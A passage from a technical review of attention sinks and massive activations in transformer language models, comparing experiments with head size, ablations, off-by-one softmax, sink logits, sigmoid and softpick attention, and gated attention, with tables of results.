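| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically. A larger space leaves more room to keep the sink token's key apart from the other keys.

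The scale of the scores may also contribute. If the entries of a query and a key are all around 1 in size, their dot product is at most about $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves a score of at most about $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 2.8 for 8 dimensions and 11.3 for 128. For one of 64 tokens to get 30% of the weight, its score must be about 3.3 higher than the others if the others are all equal. An 8-dimensional head can produce this gap by giving the other tokens negative scores or by learning larger entries, but it can then do little to distinguish those tokens from one another.

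Sinks and massive activations rise together in this series, but this doesn't establish that one depends on the other, because head size and total attention capacity also change together and the models with few sinks are worse at prediction. Two other models separate the anomalies better. One had 512 heads of dimension 8 in each layer, and the other had 8 heads of dimension 128. Their largest activations were almost equal, at 1,205 and 1,253, but their sink ratios were 11.0% and 37.1%, so activation size evidently does not determine how many heads have a sink.

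### Massive activations without sinks

For the reverse case, Sun and colleagues changed which positions counted towards the training loss. The model still processed the whole text, but in some runs the loss included only its predictions at later positions.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
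| 1–4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The model with the fewest sinks, at 1.2%, still had an activation above 7,000. Training on positions 1,024 to 4,096 left more sinks but matched the baseline's perplexity. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. They observed that heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens, aside from the first token. Attending to the first token lets a head ignore distant text that is not useful.

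This conclusion is much weaker because Sun and colleagues computed every sink ratio on 64-token texts. In the last four models, all the queries therefore came from positions that never counted towards the loss. Early tokens still had to supply useful keys and values to later ones, but in the last layer, attention at an early position affects only the prediction at that position, so training put no pressure on what the heads in that layer did there. The same heads may have strong sinks at position 3,000, where the model was trained to predict. Measuring attention at those later positions would settle this. Until then, the results show only that these models have few sinks in very short texts.

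The series also conflicts with Barbero and colleagues' finding that models trained on 128-token inputs had practically no sinks. Sun and colleagues' model trained on 256-token inputs had a sink ratio of 42.1%. That model was almost 60 times as large as Barbero and colleagues', which may explain the difference, but neither team varied model size and input length together.

### Dependence in trained models

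Even if a model can learn sinks without massive activations, it may rely on those activations once it has learned to use them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) examined this in three trained models. It first compared the layer where the first token's largest activation jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. Using eight text sequences, it then fixed the three channels with the most massive activations at zero or at the layer's median throughout the model. The table gives average attention to the first token and prediction loss before and after this change.

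| Model | Onset of massive activations | Attention before | Attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two layers before the sink | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | One layer before the sink | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Same layer as the sink | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Removing massive activations nearly eliminated the sink in Llama but not in the other two models. Massive activations appeared furthest ahead of the sink in GPT-2, yet removing them there left the sink intact, so order of onset seems a poor guide to cause here. Kiya and colleagues also saw both massive activations and the sink from layer 1 onward in Llama-3.2-3B after moving its BOS marker to the 16th position. Li suggests that Llama's combination of RMSNorm and RoPE produces the sink through a few channels, while models with the older layer normalisation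 produce it elsewhere. But the three models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate normalisation as the reason.

Li calls the effect on Llama surgical because attention to a token's own position and to the previous one hardly changed, ending at 0.044 and 0.040. The other measurements point to much broader damage. The entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly, rose from 1.37 to 3.84. In a 128-token text, perfectly even attention would have an average entropy of about 3.88, with 0.042 of the weight on a token's own position and 0.035 on the previous one. Llama's heads had therefore almost stopped distinguishing between tokens. Its loss of 14.1 was worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Fixing three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any of the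 models, so the massive channels clearly matter, but they affect far more than sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' narrower ablation also removed sinks from Llama 3 8B, which supports the view that sinks depend on massive activations in that model, but some other models kept their sinks without the compression. The causal link that both Li and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Llama therefore seems real, but it reflects how that model learned to make sinks and does not apply to sinks in general.

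### Separate roles in limiting mixing

Massive activations could still help attention sinks function even if sinks can form without them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks limit mixing among non-sink tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink token.

An identity that Li proves helps to show the first role. Let $A$ be a head's matrix of attention weights and $P$ the matrix with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere, which sends all attention to the first token. Every row of $A$ sums to one, and the first token attends only to itself, so $AP = PA = P$ and

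$$A^k = P + (A-P)^k.$$

The remainder, $(A-P)^k$, contains anything that repeated attention passes between the other tokens. If every later token gives the first one a weight of $w$, the absolute values of the entries in each later row of $A-P$ add up to $2(1-w)$. With $w=0.9$ this sum is 0.2, and after three applications it is at most 0.008. Li also measured how much the remainder could grow before dying away. In 86% of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia and 99.7% in Llama, it could grow less than when the weights in each row were randomly shuffled. However, the calculation leaves out value matrices and residual connections, and residual connections greatly slow the shrinking. Over GPT-2's 12 layers, the remainder shrank to about 0.0005 with attention alone but only to 0.41 when Li averaged each token's own state back in at every layer.

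Simple geometry makes the second role plausible. A hidden state with activations of 2,600 and −1,500 has a length of about 3,000, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by only 0.2 degrees. The same addition would turn an ordinary state of length 12.8 by 38 degrees. A massive activation therefore keeps a token's state nearly unchanged by what attention adds from other tokens. In a causal model the first token cannot attend to other tokens, so this effect matters only for later sink tokens, such as full stops. With activations this large, normalisation also nearly erases the sink token's own content before a head computes its value, so the tokens that attend to it receive almost the same vector in every text.

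On this account, massive activations are unnecessary if the sink token cannot pass anything on. Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector restored the attention sinks even with massive activations entirely suppressed. The theory could also explain why added key and value biases, gates and extra normalisation can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks, although the gates Sun and colleagues tested on individual heads removed most of both.

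Chen and colleagues ran a control that changed only the gradients, and it suppressed massive activations. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory. If massive activations existed purely to limit mixing in the forward pass, changing the gradients could shrink them only indirectly. The gradient account directly predicts that they would shrink.

### A dispensable route

*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (Sun et al., ICML 2026) describes the overlap between the two phenomena as largely an artefact of current transformer design. Its evidence for sinks without massive activations is much better than its evidence for massive activations without sinks. Several designs keep sinks with far smaller activations and no loss in perplexity, and V-scale provides similar evidence in a separate set of models. The evidence for massive activations without sinks rests on a few single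 runs and a measurement at positions where those models never learned to predict.

The stronger half of this double dissociation shows that massive activations are only one route to a sink, but not that models can do without sinks. Sinks survived in every model with changed normalisation, including the DynamicTanh model, whose first token could not become a sink in the usual way. They might have survived because the models needed to keep some heads dormant, or because training produces sinks for no useful reason. Separating these possibilities requires changing attention itself so that a head can output nothing without having to attend to any token.

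## Attention weights that may sum to less than one

If attention sinks exist because a head's weights must sum to one, models trained without that rule should not develop them. Researchers have relaxed the rule by adding a term to the softmax denominator or by replacing softmax with another function. Either change lets a head output almost nothing by giving every token a low score, as Ran-Milo's ReLU heads did in an artificial task.

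### An extra term in the denominator

The oldest proposal comes from a blog post of July 2023. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that softmax suits a forced choice between alternatives, whereas a head's contribution is optional, and put an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

If all the scores fall towards $-\infty$, these weights all go to zero. The ratio between any two weights is the same as in ordinary softmax. Since $1 = e^0$, the change is equivalent to adding a key that always scores zero and has a value vector of zero. Miller preferred this to the two remedies Bondarenko and colleagues had published a month earlier, because clipped softmax has no gradient where it clips and gates add millions of parameters. Miller was "99.44% sure" that the change would get rid of outliers, but the post contains no experiments.

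Off-by-one softmax becomes less effective at keeping a head inactive as the number of keys grows. Ten keys that all score −5 add $10e^{-5} \approx 0.067$ to the denominator, so their total weight is $0.067/1.067 \approx 0.06$. A thousand such keys add 6.7, and their total weight is 0.87. A head that is nearly inactive at the start of a text can therefore become almost fully active later, even though no token matches its query any better.

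With off-by-one softmax, a head must score 1,000 tied keys at about −11.5 each to keep their total weight at 1%. An ordinary sink token must outscore 1,000 other tokens by the same margin to take 99% of the weight. The head therefore still has to learn a wide gap in scores, and training still rewards widening it because the weights never reach exactly zero. However, the model no longer needs a token with a special key and an empty value.

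MIT HAN Lab reports that a model trained with off-by-one softmax still needed to keep several of a text's first tokens in memory to predict stably on long texts. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed to keep only that token. The lab infers from this that the off-by-one model still used ordinary tokens as sinks.

The sink logits in OpenAI's GPT OSS models replace the 1 with a term that each head $h$ learns for itself:

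$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Setting the sink logit $b_h$ to 0 gives off-by-one softmax. With a sink logit of 5, the extra term in the denominator is 148, and the 1,000 keys at −5 get a total weight of only 0.04. The disadvantage is that the head needs higher scores when it has something to add. A single key must score at least 4.6 above the sink logit to get 99% of the weight, so it needs a score of 9.6 when the sink logit is 5, compared with 4.6 when it is 0.

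### Why a sink logit is a gate

A sink logit has exactly the same effect as multiplying the output of an ordinary softmax head by a number between 0 and 1. Let $Z_i = \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$ be the ordinary denominator and $\ell_i = \ln Z_i$ its logarithm, known as the log-sum-exp of the scores. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+Z_i} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}\cdot\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_i-b)}} = \sigma(\ell_i-b)\,\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i},$$

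where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. The factor $\sigma(\ell_i - b)$ is the same for every key, so it multiplies the whole output. For $n$ keys that all score $s$, the log-sum-exp is $s + \ln n$, which is why the gate opens as the text gets longer. With 1,000 keys at −5 it is 1.9, so the gate is at 0.87 if $b = 0$ and at 0.04 if $b = 5$.

An ordinary sink is a gate of the same kind. Suppose the first token's value is zero. Let $\ell_i'$ be the log-sum-exp over the other tokens, and $\tilde o_i$ the output that softmax over those tokens alone would give. The same algebra yields

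$$o_i = \sigma(\ell_i' - s_{i1})\,\tilde o_i.$$

The first token's score $s_{i1}$ takes the place of the sink logit, but it depends on the query, whereas a sink logit is the same for every query in every text. A sink token can therefore set a different threshold for each query. MIT HAN Lab draws the same contrast between its learned sink token and OpenAI's design.

Training might therefore keep some sinks even in models that have sink logits. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) compared first-token attention layer by layer in models with 1 billion parameters. Adding a sink logit lowered first-token attention, but attention was still substantially concentrated on the first token as well as on the added term. Bae and colleagues suggest that a term that does not depend on the input gives a head too little control.

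The algebra also shows that a sink logit shrinks a head's whole output but leaves each token's share of that output unchanged, so it cannot correct a share that is too small. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the one document in its context that answers a question. The model found the right document 95.8% of the time when the collection had about 45,000 tokens, but almost always failed when it had about a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output barely changed. A sink term that depended on context length hardly helped. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents did help, because it widens the gaps between scores and so changes the shares.

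### Attention without normalisation

In softmax attention, raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight. Sigmoid attention removes this dependence by computing each weight separately, as $a_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij})$. This equals $e^{s_{ij}}/(1+e^{s_{ij}})$, which is off-by-one softmax applied to one key at a time. The weights can sum to less than one or to far more than one. Ten keys with scores of −5 get a total weight of 0.07, and 1,000 such keys get 6.7.

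In 2024, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, changing only the attention function. Some versions divided the weights by their sum and others did not. To compare the versions, they rescaled all weights to sum to one before computing the sink ratio. In the table, "ELU plus one" is $x+1$ for positive scores and $e^x$ for negative ones.

| Function of the score | Divided by the sum | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
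|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| The score itself | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models are the most informative pair because they differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their sum. Sinks appeared in 30% of heads with the division and in almost none without it, and the model without it predicted slightly better. The models without normalisation had no massive activations either. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, the sum-to-one rule causes sinks and the exact shape of softmax matters much less.

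Another model divided by the sum but allowed negative weights, and only 0.19% of its heads had a sink. This result also fits the constraint view, because with negative weights a head's output can cancel to zero. But the model's loss was worse, at 3.85.

With 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the sink ratio from 45.11% to 2.46%. The loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax, whereas sigmoid attention had done slightly better at 60 million parameters. One pair of models is not enough to tell whether the difference would keep growing with size. Gu and colleagues also did not measure how often the sigmoid heads produced an output near zero, so it is unclear whether these heads still go dormant without a sink, as the over-mixing account would require, or stay active.

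### Softpick

Sigmoid weights can be tiny but never exactly zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, designed a function that does reach zero:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}}-1,\,0)}{\sum_{l}\left|e^{s_{il}}-1\right|}.$$

A key with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator. For scores of 2, 1 and −1, the terms $e^s-1$ are 6.39, 1.72 and −0.63, and the denominator is the sum of their absolute values, 8.74. The weights are 0.73, 0.20 and 0, which total 0.93. If every score is negative, the head outputs exactly zero, however many keys there are.

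Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models of two sizes, the smaller on 52 billion tokens and the larger on 104 billion. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and ARC Easy consists of school science questions.

| Measure | 340M, softmax | 340M, softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio | 63.41% | 0% | 14.96% | 0% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.25% | 36.21% | 49.43% | 43.51% |
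| ARC Easy accuracy | 60.35% | 61.11% | 72.73% | 68.60% |
| Wikitext perplexity | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |

Softpick removed the sinks at both sizes. The smaller model performed almost as well as with softmax, and its largest activation fell from 240 to 45. The larger model performed clearly worse. With softmax, however, only 15% of the larger model's heads had a sink, compared with 63% of the smaller model's, which is evidence against the idea that larger models need their sinks.

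Softpick has defects that could explain the gap. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that in long texts the many irrelevant keys increase the denominator. Suppose one key scores 5 and 1,000 others score −5. Softmax gives the relevant key a weight of 0.96, but softpick gives it only 0.13, because each irrelevant key adds 0.99 to the denominator in softpick and 0.007 in softmax. When tested on retrieving a password from a long text, softpick did about as well as softmax or somewhat worse, although its attention was much sparser.

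They also suggest that many heads stop working. They counted a head as dead if its output was practically zero on at least 95% of tokens. After 10,000 training steps, 17% of heads in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one were dead. By the end of training, the shares had fallen to 9% and 21%.

The formula makes such heads slow to recover. Zuhri and colleagues kept negative scores in the denominator so that those scores would still receive gradients, but this works only if at least one other key scores above zero. When all the scores are negative, a small change in any of them leaves every weight at zero, so the scores receive no gradient from that position. Off-by-one softmax avoids this problem because its weights never reach zero.

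Dead heads can still be useful. Switching them off entirely in the smaller model raised Wikitext perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so the heads evidently mattered on the few tokens where they were active. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, which suggests that many of that model's dead heads were wasted.

### Comparing the variants

Zuhri and colleagues also compared several attention functions in models with 340 million parameters, each trained for only 10,000 steps. They reported no task scores because such short training produces weak models. The table gives the sink ratio at two thresholds and the largest activation by magnitude. "Rectified softmax" ignores negative scores and applies ordinary softmax to the rest.

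| Attention | Ratio at 0.2 | Ratio at 0.3 | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 47.97% | 34.89% | 271 |
| Rectified softmax | 33.08% | 25.60% | 312 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 24.38% | 16.36% | 84 |
| Sink logit | 19.34% | 8.78% | 107 |
| Softpick | 0.02% | 0.00% | 59 |

Rectified softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero, but the remaining weights still sum to one. With it, most sinks remained and the activations were the largest of all. As with Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax, being able to give individual tokens zero weight seems to matter less than being able to give every token zero weight.

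The ratios for off-by-one softmax and the sink logit may exaggerate how many sinks disappeared. Suppose a head gives the first token half of the attention that goes to real tokens, and its gate is 0.5. The first token's weight is then 0.25, which counts as a sink at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.3. The ratio can therefore fall just because the gate shrinks every weight. Gu and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the weights first, but Zuhri and colleagues describe no such step. The remaining sinks are harder to dismiss, since the first token got more than 30% of the weight in 8.78% of heads even with the sink logit available.

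### Where the attention goes

The added term in the denominator behaves like a token with no content, so it may be the new sink. Gu and colleagues tested a mechanism similar to the sink logit in their 60-million-parameter models. They gave each head a learned key with its value fixed at zero, so the threshold could vary with the query. The sink ratio for the first token fell from 18.18% to zero, but 73.34% of heads had a sink on the added key. The loss hardly changed (3.73 to 3.72), and the massive activations disappeared.

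They then fixed the added key's value at a vector of non-zero length. The share of heads that used the added key as a sink was 70.03% when the vector had length 1, 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20. At length 20, the sink was back on the first token in 25.88% of heads. All these models had practically the same loss. The sink evidently moves to wherever a head can put attention without changing its output, as the null-operation account predicts.

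*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) measured the same move with sink logits, using GPT-2-style models with 10 to 350 million parameters and training each design with three random seeds. The table gives the first token's share of the attention on real tokens, the added term's share of all attention, and the length of the first token's value vector relative to that of later tokens.

| Model | First token | Added term | Relative value length |
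|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, softmax | 6.0% | none | 0.42 |
| 124M, sink logit | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.99 |
| 350M, softmax | 11.1% | none | 0.36 |
| 350M, sink logit | 0.7% | 53.0% | 1.01 |

With a sink logit, the first token attracts almost no attention, and its value vector becomes as long as any other. The added term takes about five times as much attention as the first token received without it. Much of the additional attention seems to come from other tokens with short value vectors. At 124 million parameters, the softmax model put 36% of its attention on the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors, compared with 20% in the sink-logit model. Ordinary heads therefore seem to discard attention on many tokens, and a sink ratio for the first token alone misses most of the discarded attention.

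When Wang disturbed those short value vectors with moderate amounts of material from other texts, loss rose by 0.110 in the softmax model but only 0.021 in the sink-logit model, because the sink-logit model's attention drew less on the altered vectors.

The sink logit lowered the ordinary validation loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the three seeds gave improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, too scattered for a reliable average. These small gains show that models of this size can do without a sink on the first token, but not that they can do without null operations, since the sink logit's share of attention grew from 12% in the smallest models to more than half in the largest.

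Whether a sink logit removes the attention sink depends partly on the definition. It does if a sink must be a token, because the added term is not one, but the computation has only moved from a token to a parameter. Sigmoid attention without normalisation has no shared total and no added term to absorb what is left over. It is therefore better evidence that a model can lose its sinks altogether, while the sink logit shows more directly what the sinks were for.

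The same pattern appears, though less completely, in OpenAI's GPT OSS model with 20 billion parameters, which Wang ran on eight 1,024-token passages from Wikipedia. Half of its 24 layers use a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to recent ones. In those layers, the added term received 48% of the attention and the first token almost none. But most positions in these passages are too far from the first token to attend to it, so the 12 layers with full attention are a better test. There the added term received 34%, but in six of those layers the first token still received between 9% and 17% of the attention that went to real tokens.

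In those six layers, the first token's value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual, so attending to it affects the layers' output. Wang concludes that the layers use the first token as content. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead proposed that the first token broadcasts a constant vector. Replacing the first token's value in these layers with its value from another text would help decide between these explanations. The model's predictions should get worse if the token supplies content, but should hardly change if it broadcasts the same vector in every text.

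## Gates that let a head switch itself off

A sink logit acts as a gate whose opening depends only on the head's attention scores and one fixed number. An output gate controls the head more directly, multiplying its output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the hidden state of the token being updated. Bondarenko and colleagues tested early versions on small models in 2023, and several large models now have output gates.

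### How the gate works

Let $x_i$ be the normalised hidden state at position $i$. In the simplest version, each head has one learned vector $w$ and computes

$$o_i' = g_i \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i).$$

The gate scales the weighted sum of the values before the output matrix returns the result to the residual stream. If $w \cdot x_i = -5$, the gate is 0.007, and the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. A finer version has a separate gate for each channel of the head's output.

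As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the gate changes neither the causal mask nor the softmax, so the attention weights still sum to one. Gated models can therefore help test why sinks form: they should still have sinks if the sum-to-one rule produces them by itself, and should lose them if heads need sinks only to perform null operations. Ran-Milo's theorem does not apply to a gated head. In the theorem's artificial task, a gate that opens only at the trigger lets the head attend evenly at every other position and still output almost zero.

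*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model with one gate per head, describes the gate as an input-dependent sink. Gating has the same effect as adding $e^{-z_i}Z_i$ to the softmax denominator $Z_i$, where $z_i = w \cdot x_i$. This term grows in proportion to $Z_i$, so a gate at 0.1 stays at 0.1 regardless of the text's length, whereas a sink logit loses its effect as the number of keys grows.

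The weight on a sink token depends on how well the other keys match the query, whereas an output gate depends only on the current hidden state. If a head looks for an earlier mention of a name, its gate cannot respond to whether the search succeeded unless an earlier layer has already supplied that information. Such a head might still benefit from a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) likewise cautions that tokens may continue to act as implicit gates in models with explicit ones.

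### Results from large models

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, which uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token, and a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, which uses them all. The longest training runs covered 3.5 trillion tokens, but the results below come from mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion. "First token" is the average share of attention that goes to the first token, and the largest activation is an average over layers.

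| Gate | Average gate value | First token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On output, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
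| On output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared when each head or channel had its own output gate. In layer 21, where the first token had received 83% of the attention, its share fell to 4%. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in the dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so longer training does not seem to bring the sink back.

Extra parameters cannot explain the better predictions. The per-channel gates add 201 million parameters. Adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered it only to 5.964. The per-head gates did better than either with 1.6 million parameters, about 0.01% of the model.

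The control in the last row of the table is a gate that never falls below 0.5, so it can halve a head's output but cannot switch it off. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as with no gate. Evidently, a gate must be able to get close to zero to remove the sink.

Head outputs in the gated model are also about as small as those in the ungated model. Their entries average 0.71 in size before the gate is applied and 0.05 after it. The heads therefore still seem to perform null operations, using the gate instead of the sink, as the dormant-head account predicts, including its over-mixing version.

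Gates on the values removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues write that these gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a fall of more than a third. The remaining sink is still large, which adds to the evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

### Why gated models predict better

The per-channel gate lowered perplexity by 0.265, but much of this improvement is unrelated to sinks. The gate that never fell below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the improvement while leaving the sink in place.

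Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted sum comes between the value matrix and the output matrix, so for each head they act as a single linear map, with its capacity limited by the head's 128 channels. A gate between the two matrices makes the combination non-linear. Perplexity barely improved (6.017) with a gate after the output matrix, which leaves the combination linear.

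Qiu and colleagues also tried replacing the gate with RMSNorm, applied to each head's output separately. Perplexity fell below the baseline's, to 5.847, with almost no added parameters. This is some evidence against the view that heads must be able to do nothing, because RMSNorm makes it hard for an individual head to do so. It rescales the head's output to practically the same length at every position, apart from the learned gains, so attending to a token with a short value vector no longer makes the output small. However, several heads could still cancel one another, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how strong the sinks were in this model.

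Non-linearity cannot explain all the gains either. Qiu and colleagues suggest it as the likely reason that the gate that was the same for every input lowered perplexity by 0.109. But multiplying by a fixed number is linear, and the output matrix could absorb the factor without changing what the model can compute. The gain must come from a difference in how training proceeded or from variation between runs, and they report no repeated runs that would separate the two.

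Gates clearly help models train at high learning rates. In 48-layer dense models, doubling the peak learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 worsened perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. In a longer run at the higher rate, the ungated model failed to train. Qiu and colleagues suggest that gates help by making activations smaller, which reduces rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. But when they limited the output of every block to between −100 and 100, the ungated model still had trouble at the higher rate, so large values in the residual stream cannot be the only cause of the problem.

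These confounds make it hard to tell whether losing the sink helps a model. They matter less to whether a model can work without one, because the gated models predicted better than the baseline while putting little attention on the first token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports a small check on Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters, in which linear classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered about as much information about the next token with the gate as without it.

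### What the gate has to depend on

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues varied the gate's input in their 7-billion-parameter models and isolated the factor that matters.

| Gate depends on | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Hidden state, per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Hidden state, per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
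| Hidden state, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing, per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Nothing, per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Nothing, one gate for all heads | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The baseline's 46.0% and Qiu and colleagues' 46.7% are close only by coincidence, because the first is the share of heads with a sink and the second is a share of attention.

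A gate that takes no input multiplies a head's output by the same number in every text, so it can weaken the head but cannot switch it off for only some inputs. A positional gate can treat the tenth token differently from the hundredth, but its value does not depend on the text's content. Neither gate had much effect on the sinks. Gates that depend on the hidden state, which contains what earlier layers have gathered about the token and its context, removed most of them.

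Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit, input-dependent gate. The experiments support this because sink scores vary with the query, and the sinks disappeared only when the added gate could also vary with the query. If any added gate had removed them, the cause could have been the extra multiplication or its effect on training.

The token-embedding gate, an intermediate case, depends on which word the model is processing but not on the context. That would be enough for the head in Guo and colleagues' artificial task, which had to be active after three particular characters and dormant after all others. If some heads in a real model work this way, a token-embedding gate could replace only their sinks. But the 31.1% may also be due to chance, because it is within the range produced by changing the training settings alone. The 4.5% and 6.4% are well below that range.

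A single gate for all heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%, and the shared gate in Qiu and colleagues' study also left a large sink. Both sinks probably remain because at any position some heads have useful output and others do not, and a shared gate cannot turn off the heads that aren't useful without also turning off those that are.

Sun and colleagues' measure also detects sinks on tokens after the first, so the sinks in their gated models did not simply move to another early token.

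Fesser and colleagues describe the gate as a way to perform a null operation without sending attention to an empty token. The gate can reduce a head's output, but it can't directly replace a sink that broadcasts the same vector to many tokens. If many sinks in language models were broadcasting, we would expect more of them to remain after gating than these results show. Either most sinks serve null operations, or gated models have another way to add a constant vector.

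### Gates that depend on the values

Wang's September 2026 study seems at first to contradict these findings. At 124 million parameters, one gated model put 3.7% of its attention on the first token and another put 7.1%, while ordinary softmax put 6.0% there.

The explanation is that Wang's gates multiply each value vector before the head adds the values up, and they depend on that vector alone. The norm gate closes when the vector is short, and the projection gate closes when the vector points in a direction the head has learned to reject. The token receiving the head's output has no influence on either gate.

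Wang proves an identity that shows why this matters. Let $g_j$ be the gate on token $j$'s value, and let $Z_i$ be the total of $a_{ij}g_j$ over all tokens, which is the share of attention that gets through the gates. The head's output is

$$o_i' = Z_i\,(b_{i1}v_1 + b_{i2}v_2 + \dots), \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}g_j}{Z_i}.$$

The new weights $b_{ij}$ again sum to one. Suppose the gate is 0.01 for the first token and 0.9 for each of 99 others. With even attention, $Z_i$ is 0.89, so the head is almost fully active. To become nearly silent, the head must attend mostly to the first token, whose gate is almost closed. With 99% of the attention there, $Z_i$ falls to 0.02. Closing the gates on all the tokens would also silence the head, but it would suppress their values for every query, including those that depend on them. A value gate can therefore make a token nearly empty, but the head must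 still use that token as a sink to switch itself off.

The value vectors fit this account. With the norm gate, the first token's value was 0.65 times as long as those of later tokens, up from 0.42 in the ordinary model. With the projection gate, its length was normal, because the gate blocked the value instead of the model shrinking it. With a value gate, the model may therefore not need to shrink the sink token's value. This could be why massive activations nearly vanished with Qiu and colleagues' value gates, if those activations serve partly to erase the sink token's content.

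The two studies therefore agree that a gate can replace a sink if it depends on the receiving token, but not if it depends on the token supplying the value. Wang did not train an output gate, so the direct comparison comes from Qiu and colleagues, whose value gates left six times as much attention on the first token as their per-channel output gates did.

Wang's results also help explain why gates improve prediction. At 350 million parameters, adding a projection gate to a model that already had a sink logit lowered the loss by a further 0.0089, with a standard error of 0.0027. That model could already perform null operations, so the improvement must have another source. Wang proposes that value gates filter out irrelevant content.

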